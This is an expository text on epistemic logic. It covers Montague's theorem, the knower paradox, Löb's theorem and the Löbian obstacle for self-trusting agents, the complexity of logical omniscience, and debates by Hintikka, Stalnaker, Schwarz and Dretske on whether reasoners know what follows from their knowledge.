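Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, assumes only the truth axiom and monotonicity, and proves that an agent can never know that it does not know Ω. The proof is correct. If the agent knew this, then by the truth axiom it would not know Ω, but by monotonicity it would. Rathke's conclusion that a rational agent cannot know whether it knows everything does not follow, because Ω is only the trivial truth. Given monotonicity, an agent who does not know Ω knows nothing, so the theorem rules out knowing that you know nothing. An agent can know that it knows Ω, and in models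 with necessitation it always knows this.

*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) keeps necessitation and explains why the rule is less demanding than it seems. "Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium" is a theorem of game theory, so it is true at every world and expresses Ω. An agent can know Ω without knowing that this sentence is true, because the agent may not know that the sentence expresses Ω. Holliday avoids the 1998 theorem's conclusion by weakening its second assumption. He also keeps agglomeration, but limits monotonicity to events the agent is aware of.

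Distribution can then fail although necessitation holds. An agent may know p and p→q, and therefore p∧q, but not know q because it is unaware of q. This is possible because Holliday's agents are aware of events, not sentences. No one could understand the sentence p→q without understanding q, but an event has no parts that the agent must also be aware of.

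## What goes wrong when sentences can speak of their own being known?

So far K has been an operator, which, like ¬, turns one formula into another. But we can also read "the agent knows that the alarm is on" as a statement that the agent knows the sentence "the alarm is on". Knowledge is then a predicate, like "is even", that applies to names of sentences. In a theory that contains arithmetic, a knowledge predicate cannot obey both the truth axiom and necessitation.

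### Operators and predicates

Kurt Gödel showed how to give every formula a code number, which can serve as its name in arithmetic. We write ⌜φ⌝ for the code of φ, much as we put quotation marks around a sentence to name it. Let Known(x) mean "the agent knows the sentence with code x". Then Known⌜p⌝ corresponds to Kp.

Because Known(x) is a formula, we can use it to generalise, writing "Ben knows everything Ann knows" as a single sentence that begins with "for all x". The operator K does not allow this, because Kx is not a formula when x stands for a number, just as ¬x is not. Halbach (2020), in *Modal Predicates*, considers this the main drawback of operators. With an operator, "what is known is true" becomes an infinite list of formulas Kφ→φ, and we cannot deny an infinite list by putting ¬ in front of it.

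The predicate also makes self-reference possible. By the *diagonal lemma*, for every formula A(x) there is a sentence ψ such that arithmetic proves ψ↔A(⌜ψ⌝).

1. Let sub(n) be the code of the result of taking the formula with code n and putting the number n in place of its variable. A computer could calculate sub(n), and arithmetic can express it.
2. The formula A(sub(x)) has a code. Call it m.
3. Let ψ be A(sub(m)). This is what we get by putting m for x in the formula with code m, so sub(m) is the code of ψ itself.

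### Montague's theorem

In 1963 Richard Montague proved that arithmetic becomes inconsistent if we add a knowledge predicate with the truth axiom and necessitation. We derive the contradiction by first applying the diagonal lemma to "the agent knows the negation of the sentence with code x". This gives a sentence D equivalent to "¬D is known".

1. D↔Known⌜¬D⌝ (diagonal lemma)
2. Known⌜¬D⌝→¬D (truth axiom)
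3. D→¬D (1, 2, PL)
4. ¬D (3, PL)
5. Known⌜¬D⌝ (4, Nec)
6. D (1, 5, PL)

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. The proof does not use the distribution axiom, and it applies necessitation correctly, since line 4 is a theorem, not an assumption.

The sentence ¬D is easier to grasp than D. By line 1 it is equivalent to ¬Known⌜¬D⌝, so it amounts to "this sentence is not known". In *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, Gorbow (2023) reports that Montague's own proof used a sentence of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the argument in words. If the sentence were false, someone would know it, and it would therefore be true. So it is true. But we have just proved it, so we know it, and it is therefore false.

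The theorem requires very little arithmetic. Petzolt (2008), in *A Paradox Remains*, states it for Robinson arithmetic, a weak system without mathematical induction. The theorem also applies to truth, because a truth predicate would obey the truth axiom and necessitation too. As *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) points out, Montague's result therefore generalises Alfred Tarski's theorem that no consistent theory containing arithmetic has a predicate True for which it proves True⌜φ⌝↔φ for every sentence φ.

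### The knower paradox

Three years earlier, Kaplan and Montague (1960), in *A paradox regained*, had reached a contradiction without the full rule of necessitation. They were working on the surprise examination, a puzzle about a teacher who announces an examination that the students will not be able to foresee. Their simplified version, the *paradox of the knower*, makes three assumptions:

- the truth axiom;
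- the agent knows every instance of the truth axiom;
- if arithmetic proves φ→ψ and the agent knows φ, then the agent knows ψ (closure).

Take D as before, and let T be the instance Known⌜¬D⌝→¬D of the truth axiom.

1. T→¬D (provable in arithmetic, by lines 1 to 4 above)
2. Known⌜T⌝ (the agent knows the truth axiom)
3. Known⌜¬D⌝ (1, 2, closure)
4. D (3, choice of D)
5. T (truth axiom)
6. ¬D (1, 5, MP)

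Necessitation would give line 2 immediately, because T is an axiom. Without necessitation, we have to assume line 2 separately and use closure to infer that the agent knows ¬D from the fact that the agent knows T.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's version divides closure into two parts: the agent knows the theorems of arithmetic, and the distribution axiom holds. Distribution matters in this form of the paradox because an agent who starts with only arithmetic and the truth axiom needs it to come to know ¬D. With unrestricted necessitation, the agent would know ¬D directly.

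### Provability and Löb's theorem

Arithmetic already has a predicate that resembles knowledge. Prov(x) means "Peano arithmetic proves the sentence with code x", where Peano arithmetic is the standard axiom system for the natural numbers. Write □φ for Prov⌜φ⌝. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three conditions that Martin Löb formulated for this predicate, now called the *derivability conditions*:

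- if arithmetic proves φ, it proves □φ (necessitation);
- arithmetic proves □(φ→ψ)→(□φ→□ψ) (distribution);
- arithmetic proves □φ→□□φ (positive introspection).

Necessitation holds because checking a proof is a finite calculation, which arithmetic can reproduce. By Montague's theorem, if arithmetic is consistent, it cannot also prove □φ→φ for every φ. This is surprising, because every sentence that Peano arithmetic proves is true of the natural numbers, so every instance of □φ→φ is true. By Löb's theorem, **arithmetic proves □φ→φ only if it already proves φ**.

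For the proof, suppose that arithmetic proves □φ→φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ".

1. L→(□L→φ) (choice of L)
2. □(L→(□L→φ)) (1, necessitation)
3. □L→□(□L→φ) (2, distribution)
4. □L→(□□L→□φ) (3, distribution, PL)
5. □L→□□L (positive introspection)
6. □L→□φ (4, 5, PL)
7. □L→φ (6 and the supposition, PL)
8. L (7, choice of L)
9. □L (8, necessitation)
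10. φ (7, 9, MP)

Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952, whether sentences equivalent to their own provability are provable. They all are, because if arithmetic proves φ↔□φ, it proves □φ→φ, and so by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

If we added the truth axiom for a theory's own provability predicate, the theory would prove every sentence. The single instance □(0=1)→0=1 would be enough. Since 0=1 is refutable, that instance is equivalent to ¬□(0=1), the statement that the theory is consistent. A consistent theory that meets the three conditions therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

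We can safely add □φ→φ for every φ if □ still means provability in the *old* system, Peano arithmetic. The new theory is stronger and all its axioms are true, but it no longer obeys necessitation. It proves ¬□(0=1) but does not prove □¬□(0=1), because the old system cannot prove its own consistency.

Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised artificial agents, call a related difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes 2013 work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on agents that act only on what they can prove and may build successors. To trust a successor that uses the same proof system, such an agent would need to prove that whatever the system proves is true, which Löb's theorem prevents. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that systems might avoid the problem by estimating quantities from heuristic arguments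 instead of proving statements.

### Why the operator is consistent

A model with a single world, accessible from itself, shows that the logic S5 is consistent even though it includes both the truth axiom and necessitation. In this model Kφ has the same truth value as φ, so the truth axiom becomes φ→φ and the other axioms are equally trivial. Every theorem of S5 is therefore true at this world, so S5 cannot prove a contradiction.

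Adding arithmetic makes no difference. We can let the one world contain the natural numbers, with "plus" and "times" having their usual meanings, and all the axioms of arithmetic are true there too. The diagonal lemma still holds for arithmetical formulas such as "x is even", but it does not provide a formula D equivalent to K¬D. In the one-world model, K¬D has the same truth value as ¬D, so such a D would be equivalent to its own negation, which is impossible.

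This model does not work for the predicate, because Known(x) would have to be true of exactly the codes of true sentences, including those that contain Known, and Tarski's theorem rules that out.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, argues that the consistency of the operator version does little to solve the problem, because people can reason about self-referential sentences and a logic of human knowledge should include them. If we add to S5, for every formula φ, a formula L equivalent to KL→φ, Löb's proof works with K in place of □, and every φ becomes a theorem. The usual logic of belief becomes inconsistent too. It replaces the truth axiom with the principle that no agent believes a contradiction, and as we saw with 0=1, that principle is inconsistent with Löb's theorem.

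Ahrenbach points out that logicians already add self-referential formulas when they define common knowledge. If C means "it is common knowledge that φ", then C is equivalent to "φ is true, and everyone knows C". This formula is harmless, and S5 with common knowledge has ordinary possible-worlds models. On the right-hand side of D↔K¬D, D appears under a negation, and on the right-hand side of L↔(KL→φ), L appears in the antecedent of a conditional. C appears in neither position in its own equivalence, so we can allow some self-reference without having to allow D or L.

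Giving up positive introspection would block Löb's proof, but it would not protect a logic that allows D, because Montague's proof uses only necessitation and the truth axiom.

### Restricting necessitation

Line 5 of Montague's proof applies necessitation to ¬D, which we derived from the truth axiom. One response is to prohibit such uses. Dean (2014), in *Montague's Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic*, rejects the unrestricted rule because he finds that it depends on an intuitively invalid principle about proofs. In 1960 John Myhill proposed applying the rule only to arithmetical sentences. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) presents a paradox that defeats Myhill's restriction, and proves that under a different restriction, a weakened form of S4 with a knowledge predicate is consistent with arithmetic.

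Restricting the necessitation rule does not remove the knower paradox if we still assume that the agent knows the truth axiom. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) therefore keeps the truth axiom but weakens the assumption that the agent knows it. This means abandoning possible-worlds models, in which necessitation always holds.

Someone who accepts this response while keeping closure also faces a philosophical problem. They assert T, an instance of the truth axiom, but must deny that even an ideal reasoner knows T, so it is hard to see what entitles them to assert it. Provability is a partial precedent, because we can accept that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true although Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. But we then rely on principles from outside Peano arithmetic, whereas the ideal reasoner was supposed to know whatever we can work out.

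### Dropping closure

Grim (1988) argues in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* that we underestimate the knower paradox if we blame it on closure, which some philosophers reject for reasons unrelated to self-reference. Hintikka had defended closure as an idealisation, true in a world where everyone follows up the consequences of what they know. According to Grim, the paradox proves that a knower who does this is impossible, not merely that none exists. He reads the same assumptions as claims about an omniscient God and concludes that omniscience is impossible too.

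The paradox also needs very little closure. The agent has to infer ¬D from T, which takes a few lines of propositional logic once we have D. If closure failed here, an agent who can prove far harder theorems would be unable to know the result of this short proof. Dropping closure also doesn't block Montague's theorem, which does not rely on it.

### Typing the predicate

Tarski handled truth with a hierarchy of predicates, and we can treat knowledge the same way. Known₀ applies only to sentences that contain no knowledge predicate, Known₁ applies to sentences that contain at most Known₀, and so on. A sentence D equivalent to Known₁⌜¬D⌝ contains Known₁, so the truth axiom for Known₁ does not apply to it, and line 2 of Montague's proof is no longer available.

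Grim objects that our ordinary word "know" has no such levels, and that the hierarchy leaves us unable to speak of all knowledge at once. "God knows all truths" could not belong to any level, because it is meant to cover truths of every level. Gorbow says the hierarchy also severely limits reasoning about common knowledge, which refers to itself.

Gorbow's alternative uses one knowledge predicate for all sentences, along with a truth predicate. The truth axiom becomes the single sentence "for every x, if Known(x), then True(x)". Necessitation and distribution both hold, and he proves that the system is consistent. Montague's proof fails because it needs to get from Known⌜¬D⌝ to ¬D, and here we can only get as far as True⌜¬D⌝. The system lets us infer φ when True⌜φ⌝ is a *theorem*, but it does not have True⌜φ⌝→φ as an axiom for every φ.

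This seems the most promising way to keep a knowledge predicate, because it retains both principles and still lets us generalise about knowledge. But it moves the difficulty from knowledge to truth. We can say that whatever is known is true, but by Montague's theorem there are sentences, such as ¬D, for which the system cannot prove the corresponding conditional, Known⌜¬D⌝→¬D.

### Keeping to the operator

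Most epistemic logicians avoid the problem by using an operator. Halbach attributes the dominance of operators since the 1960s to Montague's theorem and the success of possible-worlds models. This approach loses generality, as he describes, and attempts to restore it can bring the paradox back.

Suppose we allow quantifiers over what is known, so that "for every p, if Kp, then p" is a formula. Suppose we can also express "x is the code of a sentence meaning that p". We can then define a predicate:

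Known(x) means that, for some p, x is the code of a sentence meaning that p, and Kp.

Grim shows that the knower paradox returns for this predicate, even though K is still an operator. We could block the paradox by dividing the quantifiers or the meaning relation into levels, but then the operator has the same disadvantages as the hierarchy. *Operators in the paradox of the knower* (1993) likewise argues that using an operator is not enough.

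Self-reference can also come from what the agent knows about itself. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) gives a short proof of a theorem by William Reinhardt about a machine whose program lists the codes of everything the machine knows. Arithmetic can describe what a given program lists, so the diagonal lemma gives an arithmetical sentence φ equivalent to "this program does not list ⌜φ⌝". If the machine knows that the program is its own, it knows that φ is equivalent to ¬Kφ. If it also knows the truth axiom, it can prove φ as we proved ¬D, and so it knows φ, but φ is true only if the machine does not know it. So no such machine can know both its own program and that everything it knows is true, even though K is an operator throughout.

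## What is logical omniscience, and what can a model that assumes it describe?

The distribution axiom and the necessitation rule together imply logical omniscience, which no person or computer has. A model that assumes it may still be useful, depending on what we want to model and which kinds of omniscience cause problems for that purpose.

### The forms of omniscience and their sources

Jago's *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (2006) lists seven forms of omniscience. The table adds agglomeration and gives the source of each form in system K.

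| What the agent knows | In symbols | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Every valid formula | if φ is a theorem, so is Kφ | necessitation |
| Consequences by known implication | K(φ→ψ)→(Kφ→Kψ) | distribution axiom |
| Consequences by valid implication | if φ→ψ is a theorem, so is Kφ→Kψ | both principles, which yield monotonicity |
| Equivalents of what it knows | if φ↔ψ is a theorem, so is Kφ↔Kψ | monotonicity, applied in both directions |
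| Each half of a conjunction it knows | K(φ∧ψ)→(Kφ∧Kψ) | monotonicity |
| Weaker "or" statements | Kφ→K(φ∨ψ) | monotonicity |
| Conjunctions of separate pieces of knowledge | (Kφ∧Kψ)→K(φ∧ψ) | both principles |
| Whatever follows from any number of things it knows | if (φ₁∧…∧φₙ)→ψ is a theorem, so is (Kφ₁∧…∧Kφₙ)→Kψ | both principles, and equivalent to the pair |

Jago mistakenly states that knowledge of all valid formulas and closure under valid implication together entail closure under known implication. The agent who never combines the manual with the panel is a counterexample, because necessitation and monotonicity hold for it but distribution fails. However, an agent who knows every valid formula and whose knowledge is closed under known implication also has knowledge closed under valid implication.

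The necessitation rule alone guarantees that an agent knows every tautology, however long, but not that it can apply any of them to what it has observed. An agent who knows nothing satisfies the distribution axiom, so that axiom alone doesn't guarantee knowledge of any tautology.

The effects of distribution are nevertheless harder to limit. Suppose we keep distribution but drop necessitation, and assume only that the agent knows every instance of the six simple axiom schemes from which Hakli and Negri derive propositional logic. Every tautology has a proof that starts from these axioms and uses only modus ponens. The agent knows the axioms by assumption, and whenever it knows two lines φ and φ→ψ, distribution ensures that it knows ψ. The agent is therefore omniscient about propositional logic. It knows every tautology, even one whose proof has a billion lines, because there is no limit on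 how many times distribution can be applied.

### Everyone's omniscience is common knowledge

With several agents, the idealisation goes further. Write Eφ for "everyone knows φ" and Cφ for "φ is common knowledge". Fagin and colleagues prove a rule for C that they call the induction rule:

if φ→E(ψ∧φ) is valid, so is φ→Cψ.

The antecedent means that whenever φ is true, everyone knows both ψ and φ. So φ is also true at every world that anyone considers possible. Everyone at those worlds then knows ψ and φ too, and we can repeat the argument any number of times.

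Now let ψ be any theorem, and let ⊤ be a simple tautology.

1. ψ∧⊤ (a theorem, because ψ and ⊤ are)
2. E(ψ∧⊤) (1, necessitation for each agent)
3. ⊤→E(ψ∧⊤) (2, PL)
4. ⊤→Cψ (3, induction rule)
5. Cψ (4, PL)

Every theorem is therefore common knowledge, including theorems about what the agents know. If φ is a theorem, so is "Ben knows φ", and so is every instance of the distribution axiom for Ben. So Ann knows that Ben is logically omniscient, Ben knows that she knows this, and so on.

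The muddy children rely on this. Suppose the three children, Ann, Ben and Cleo, are all muddy, and their father has announced that at least one child is muddy. All three answer "no" to his first two questions and "yes" to the third. Before the third question, Ann reasons as follows. If she were clean, Ben would see mud only on Cleo. Ben would then think that if he were clean too, Cleo would have seen no mud and answered "yes" the first time. As Cleo answered "no", Ben would have concluded that he was muddy and answered "yes" the second time. But he answered "no", so Ann must be muddy.

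Ann needs Ben to be a good reasoner and to be sure that Cleo is one too. If Ben thought Cleo might just be slow, he would learn nothing from her first "no", and Ann would learn nothing from his second. Each additional muddy child adds another level to this requirement. Fagin and colleagues therefore assume in the puzzle that the children's intelligence is common knowledge.

### How hard it is to work out what follows

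Suppose an agent knows a propositional formula φ, and we want to find out whether it must also know ψ. In system K, Kφ→Kψ is a theorem if and only if φ→ψ is, so we have to check whether φ→ψ is a tautology. One way to check is to write out a truth table, which has 2ⁿ rows for n atoms.

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in the problem's length n, such as n². Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the gap between polynomial and exponential growth to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length. If n is 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation before any computer can go through 2ⁿ cases.

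There may be a much faster method than the truth table. The class P contains the problems that an efficient method can solve, and the class NP contains those whose proposed solutions we can check efficiently, as we can check a completed sudoku. If a formula is not a tautology, some row of its truth table makes it false, and anyone who sees that row can quickly confirm this. Finding such a row is therefore a problem in NP, and it is among the hardest, because every other problem in NP translates into it. So an efficient method of recognising tautologies exists if and only if P = NP, which nobody has proved or disproved.

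Deciding whether a formula is a theorem can be even harder when the formula contains knowledge operators. Fagin and colleagues classify the difficulty of this problem for several logics.

| Logic | Difficulty of recognising theorems |
|---|---|
| S5 with one agent | the same as for tautologies |
| System K with any number of agents; S5 with two or more | complete for polynomial space |
| System K with common knowledge; S5 with common knowledge and two or more agents | complete for exponential time |

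In S5 with one agent, any formula that is not a theorem has a countermodel with no more worlds than the formula has symbols. Checking such a countermodel is about as easy as checking a row of a truth table.

In system K, and in S5 with two agents who have information about each other's information, nested knowledge operators can require many more worlds. For some short formulas, every countermodel is shaped like a tree that doubles at every level. But a search does not need to keep the whole tree in memory. In Hakli and Negri's sequent calculus, each premise is smaller than its conclusion, so no branch of a search is very long, and the search can handle one branch at a time. "Complete for polynomial space" means that a polynomial amount of memory is enough to solve the problem, and that the problem is as hard as any other solvable with that much memory.

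With common knowledge, even one branch can be too long to store, because a short formula can require a chain of worlds that represent all the n-digit binary numbers in order. These logics provably have no polynomial-time method, whether or not P equals NP.

In predicate logic, which adds "all" and "some", omniscience requires more than a computer can do. As Aaronson recounts, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can sort mathematical statements into those that a given system of axioms proves, those it refutes and those it leaves undecided. A computer can keep listing theorems, but it may be unable to determine whether a statement that has not yet appeared ever will. An omniscient agent given only the axioms would know all the theorems. If it also had negative introspection, it would know which statements it did not know, so it could do the sorting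 that no machine can do.

Omniscience limited to short proofs would still demand a great deal of an agent. Aaronson describes a 1956 letter from Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann, in which Gödel considered a machine that could find any proof of up to n symbols in a number of steps roughly proportional to n or n². Gödel thought such a machine could take over a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

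This difficulty doesn't appear in a finished model. If the model is finite, we can check whether Kφ is true at a world in time at most proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of φ. But we have to construct the model first. A model of twenty muddy children needs 2²⁰ worlds, which is over a million. For someone who knows the rules of sudoku and the printed digits of a puzzle with one solution, exactly one of the 2⁷²⁹ combinations of atoms is accessible, and we have to solve the puzzle to find out which.

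### Hintikka's defence

Hintikka was aware of the problem when he published *Knowledge and Belief* in 1962. According to Jago, he replied that his rules concern what people can defend, not what they have worked out. Suppose Ben tells us that he knows the rule p→q and knows that the alarm is on, but does not know whether the siren is sounding. We can show him, by an argument he would accept, that what he says he knows implies that the siren is sounding. It would then be irrational for him to keep saying that he does not know. Hintikka called such a combination of claims *indefensible* and distinguished this from inconsistency.

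The philosopher Roderick Chisholm found the word misleading. If Ben has not drawn the conclusion, then the statement that he does not know q is true. Nothing is wrong with the statement, though we might criticise Ben for failing to think.

Jago's more serious objection is to Hintikka's test of whether the agent would accept an argument. Nearly everyone would accept that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time, so by this test it would be indefensible to deny knowing it. But this is not a truth of logic, and Hintikka's rules do not imply that anyone knows it. In other cases the rules imply that an agent knows something she would reject. Timothy Williamson imagines a conspiracy theorist who thinks that "all foxes are foxes" can be true only if foxes exist, and that they do not. No argument will persuade her of this logical truth, and other logical truths are too long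 for anyone to read.

We could repair the test by dropping the agent's consent and requiring only that there is a logical proof of q from what the agent knows. The test would then agree with the rules in every case, but it would no longer support them, because it would assume that someone who knows p also counts as knowing q when q follows from p, which is what we wanted to justify.

In *Is Epistemic Logic Possible?* (1972), Max Hocutt drew a sceptical conclusion from this circularity. He argued that if indefensibility depends only on what follows from what, then epistemic logic is ordinary logic applied to the contents of knowledge claims, and there is nothing epistemic about it.

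Hocutt's objection seems right about the two principles taken alone. Let Kφ mean "φ follows from what the agent knows". A valid formula follows from anything, so necessitation holds. If φ and φ→ψ both follow from what the agent knows, so does ψ, so distribution holds too. The proof would be the same if we replaced "knows" with "hopes" or "has written down". But the objection is not true of epistemic logic as a whole. The truth axiom would fail for hopes, and the conclusions the children reach in the muddy children puzzle depend on who can see whom. The objection is therefore compatible with a logic of knowledge, but it gives us no reason to think that knowledge itself, as opposed to what follows from it, obeys the two principles.

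Hintikka himself was not satisfied with this defence. In 1975 he proposed admitting worlds that look possible to the agent but contain hidden contradictions. This is one of several repairs to the semantics that give up omniscience.

### Knowledge as information

Many computer scientists read Kφ as "φ follows from the agent's information" rather than as knowledge in the ordinary sense. They call this *implicit* knowledge, while *explicit* knowledge is what the agent has recognised or can use. Fagin and colleagues think the distribution axiom and the necessitation rule may both be reasonable on the implicit reading.

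A related notion, *distributed knowledge*, shows why one might want to describe information that nobody has put together. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob doesn't love Carol. Neither knows that Bob loves Susan, but they could deduce it by pooling their information. The group therefore has distributed knowledge that Bob loves Susan, which is a fact about the group's information and holds even if Alice and Charlie never meet. Distributed knowledge obeys the distribution axiom, but this doesn't mean that the group has performed a deduction.

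The implicit reading suits computer networks particularly well. Each component has a local state, such as the contents of its memory, and one world is accessible from another if the component's local state is the same in both. Suppose a receiver sends an acknowledgement only after a message arrives. In every world where the sender's memory contains the acknowledgement, the message has arrived. So a sender that has the acknowledgement knows that the message has arrived and can safely delete its copy.

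The engineer, not the sender, makes the inferences here, when proving that the design is safe. Treating the sender as logically omniscient is harmless for this purpose, because the engineer only needs to establish whether the sender's state contains enough information to justify the action.

The reading is misleading when the situation involves someone's inability to compute something. In common forms of public-key encryption, the recipient publishes the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Real products have hundreds of digits, but suppose the published number is 1591. Its prime factors are 43 and 37 at every world, so in the model an eavesdropper who knows the number also implicitly knows the factors, which are enough to decrypt every message. A possible-worlds model therefore cannot represent the protection encryption gives. Aaronson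 pointed out in 2011 that most of the cryptography on the internet depended on numbers being harder to factor than to multiply.

The muddy children puzzle is another case where having the information is not enough. Fagin and colleagues note that a child who was not very bright might have enough information to settle whether she is muddy but be unable to do the reasoning needed to answer "yes". So the solution to the puzzle requires children who are ideal reasoners, at least for deductions of this length.

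### Why idealise?

Turing had already described the assumption in general terms. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, Turing attributes to philosophers and mathematicians the idea that when a fact comes to mind, all its consequences come to mind at the same time. He called this "a very useful assumption under many circumstances", but said that people too easily forget it is false.

In *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker asked what could justify assuming logical omniscience. One possible justification is that the limits of reasoning sometimes make little difference, just as air resistance makes little difference to a stone that falls off a table. The agent at the alarm panel has only one short inference to make, so a model that assumes the agent knows the conclusion will rarely be wrong.

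Stalnaker objects that the assumption distorts any situation in which agents reason, because logically omniscient agents have no use for deductive reasoning. They have no use for deliberation either, if that means working out what to do given what one knows and wants. In chess, for example, the rules determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, so a logically omniscient agent who knew the rules would know the answer, along with the best move in every position, and would have no reason to think before moving. Such an agent also couldn't learn anything from a calculator or a proof, because learning in these models means ruling out worlds, and a mathematical truth holds at all of them.

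Assuming logical omniscience is awkward for a theory of knowledge. One of the main reasons for describing what people know is to explain how they inquire and decide, and logically omniscient people would have much less to inquire into or decide.

Scientists also idealise to isolate one mechanism among several. A physicist may begin with a frictionless surface, even if friction is large in practice, because the laws of motion are easier to find that way. We could similarly study how information rules out possibilities and leave the limits of memory and attention for later. This is a good reason to study the possible-worlds model, but physicists can later add a term for friction and recover the behaviour of real objects, while the possible-worlds model doesn't show how to add limited reasoning. Changing the number of worlds or the accessibility relations doesn't help, because the distribution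 axiom and the necessitation rule still hold after any such change.

Omniscience could also be a standard for how we *ought* to reason. This is partly right, because whoever accepts the premises of a valid argument and denies its conclusion has made a mistake. But it doesn't follow that we ought to draw every conclusion we can. An agent who sees that the alarm is on could infer that the alarm is on or it is Tuesday, that the alarm is on or it is Wednesday, and so on without end, but it would be better to leave the building. Trying to get as close as possible to omniscience would be a bad policy for an agent with limited time.

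Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, rejects logical omniscience as a standard even for ideal agents. He criticizes probabilism, the view that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, which implies that a rational person is certain of every logical truth. Defenders commonly say that this is a fair requirement for an *ideally* rational person, but Dogramaci argues that no interpretation of "ideally rational" makes that defence work. A more modest standard avoids the difficulty by using the distribution axiom and the necessitation rule to identify the conclusions an agent is entitled to draw, without requiring the agent to draw them.

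Finally, one may use the idealised model for lack of a better one. Possible worlds give a clear account of what information is, and for a long time there was no equally clear account of having only some of the consequences of one's information. This explains why the model is so common, but it does not make its predictions about real agents more accurate.

### Ignorance or lack of access?

Stalnaker diagnoses logical omniscience as a problem about *access* to information. He observes that "Are 43 and 37 the prime factors of 1591?" is easier to answer than "What are the prime factors of 1591?" To answer the first question, we can just multiply 43 by 37 and check that both are prime. For the second, we might have to try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on until we reach 37, the twelfth prime.

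In a possible-worlds model the two questions do not differ, because they have the same answer, and that answer is true at every world, so every agent knows it. But a person may be able to answer the first question at once and the second only after several minutes, or not at all. Whether the person "knows" the factors therefore seems to depend on what they need the information for.

The gap widens as the numbers grow. According to Aaronson, the school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps, while the fastest factoring method known in 2011 took roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps.

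Schwarz develops the same diagnosis in the 2026 essay *Logical omniscience*. He first sets aside cases in which an apparent gap in someone's knowledge of necessary truths is really ignorance about words. Someone walking around in a T-shirt may say, "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit." They are sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, so they are not in doubt about the weather. They don't know what temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refers to, which is an ordinary contingent fact. Holliday similarly points out that an agent can know a proposition without knowing that a particular theorem expresses it.

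But this explanation does not cover every case. Schwarz imagines making a chess move without seeing that it allows his opponent to force checkmate in two moves. Afterwards, someone could explain that the opponent can move a bishop to a certain square, that Schwarz then has only two replies, and that each of them allows a checkmate. None of this would be new information to him, since he knew how the bishop moves and could see where it was. He calls the problem "one of access, not ignorance", because he had all the information he needed but had not put it together.

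In his other example, he taught his ten-year-old daughter that a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b, for instance, is divisible by 3 exactly when a + b is.

1. The number is 10a + b.
2. 10a is 9a + a, so the number is 9a + (a + b).
3. 9a is always divisible by 3.
4. So dividing the number by 3 leaves the same remainder as dividing a + b by 3.

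At no point, Schwarz writes, could she have said that she didn't know that. The explanation made explicit what she had known all along.

Jago takes nearly the opposite view, that we do gain new information through deduction. He argues that mathematicians surely learned something new when they saw the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The disagreement is partly about the word "information". The girl and the mathematicians all gained information if that means becoming able to answer a question they couldn't answer before, but not if it means ruling out possible worlds. Schwarz's description is convincing for the lesson because every step was already easy for his daughter. It is much less convincing for Fermat's Last Theorem, which took more than three hundred years to prove. Saying that mathematicians had known the theorem all along and merely lacked access to it would stretch the word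 "know" too far. Access comes in degrees, and we no longer count information as knowledge when it is too hard to reach.

A model of limited access would have to represent these degrees. One proposal combines Stalnaker's idea that mathematical ignorance is ignorance of what sentences mean with his idea that people store their information in separate fragments. The first idea is not enough by itself. Someone who knows what "43", "37", "times" and "1591" mean has all the information needed to work out that "43 times 37 is 1591" is true. If their knowledge of meanings obeyed the two principles, they would know this immediately. Fragmentation blocks the inference because the agent may never combine the separate pieces. The agent who kept the manual and the panel apart is a simple model of this.

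*Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* argues that the combination still fails, even if we grant any degree of fragmentation short of the most extreme. Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds. He doubts that his blunder at chess came from believing in an impossible situation where the move was safe, because there is no plausible way to say what that situation would be like. But he also considers fragmentation too crude. Typically, a person can easily combine two or three of the relevant facts but not seven or eight. It is hard to see why the person can combine any of the facts if they are in separate fragments, or why the person can't combine them all if they are in the same one.

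Schwarz suggests that we often store information in one form and need it in another. The conversion may be too difficult, or we may not find the right item among everything we have stored. A realistic model would have to represent such failures without assuming too much about how a particular mind works, for example that it stores information as sentences. He is not sure this is possible. Failures of access may depend on so many details of how an agent stores and retrieves information that they follow no simple general laws.

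## Would a perfect reasoner know everything that follows from what it knows?

Some philosophers reject the distribution axiom even for an agent who draws every inference. They hold that such an agent can know φ and φ→ψ without knowing ψ. Dretske (1970), in *Epistemic Operators*, set aside failures of reasoning by imagining that we were all "ideally astute logicians". Holliday (2014), in *Epistemic Closure and Epistemic Logic I*, takes this to mean that the agent knows every valid formula and believes every logical consequence of what it believes. Such an agent satisfies necessitation by definition. If it knows φ and φ→ψ, it also believes ψ, and the dispute is over whether that belief always amounts to knowledge.

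### The zebra and the mule

Suppose you take your son to the zoo, see some striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras", and tell him that they are zebras. Most people would say that you know this. If the animals are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo has cleverly disguised. But Dretske thought you do not know that they are not disguised mules. You have not examined them closely or asked the staff, and disguised mules would have stripes too.

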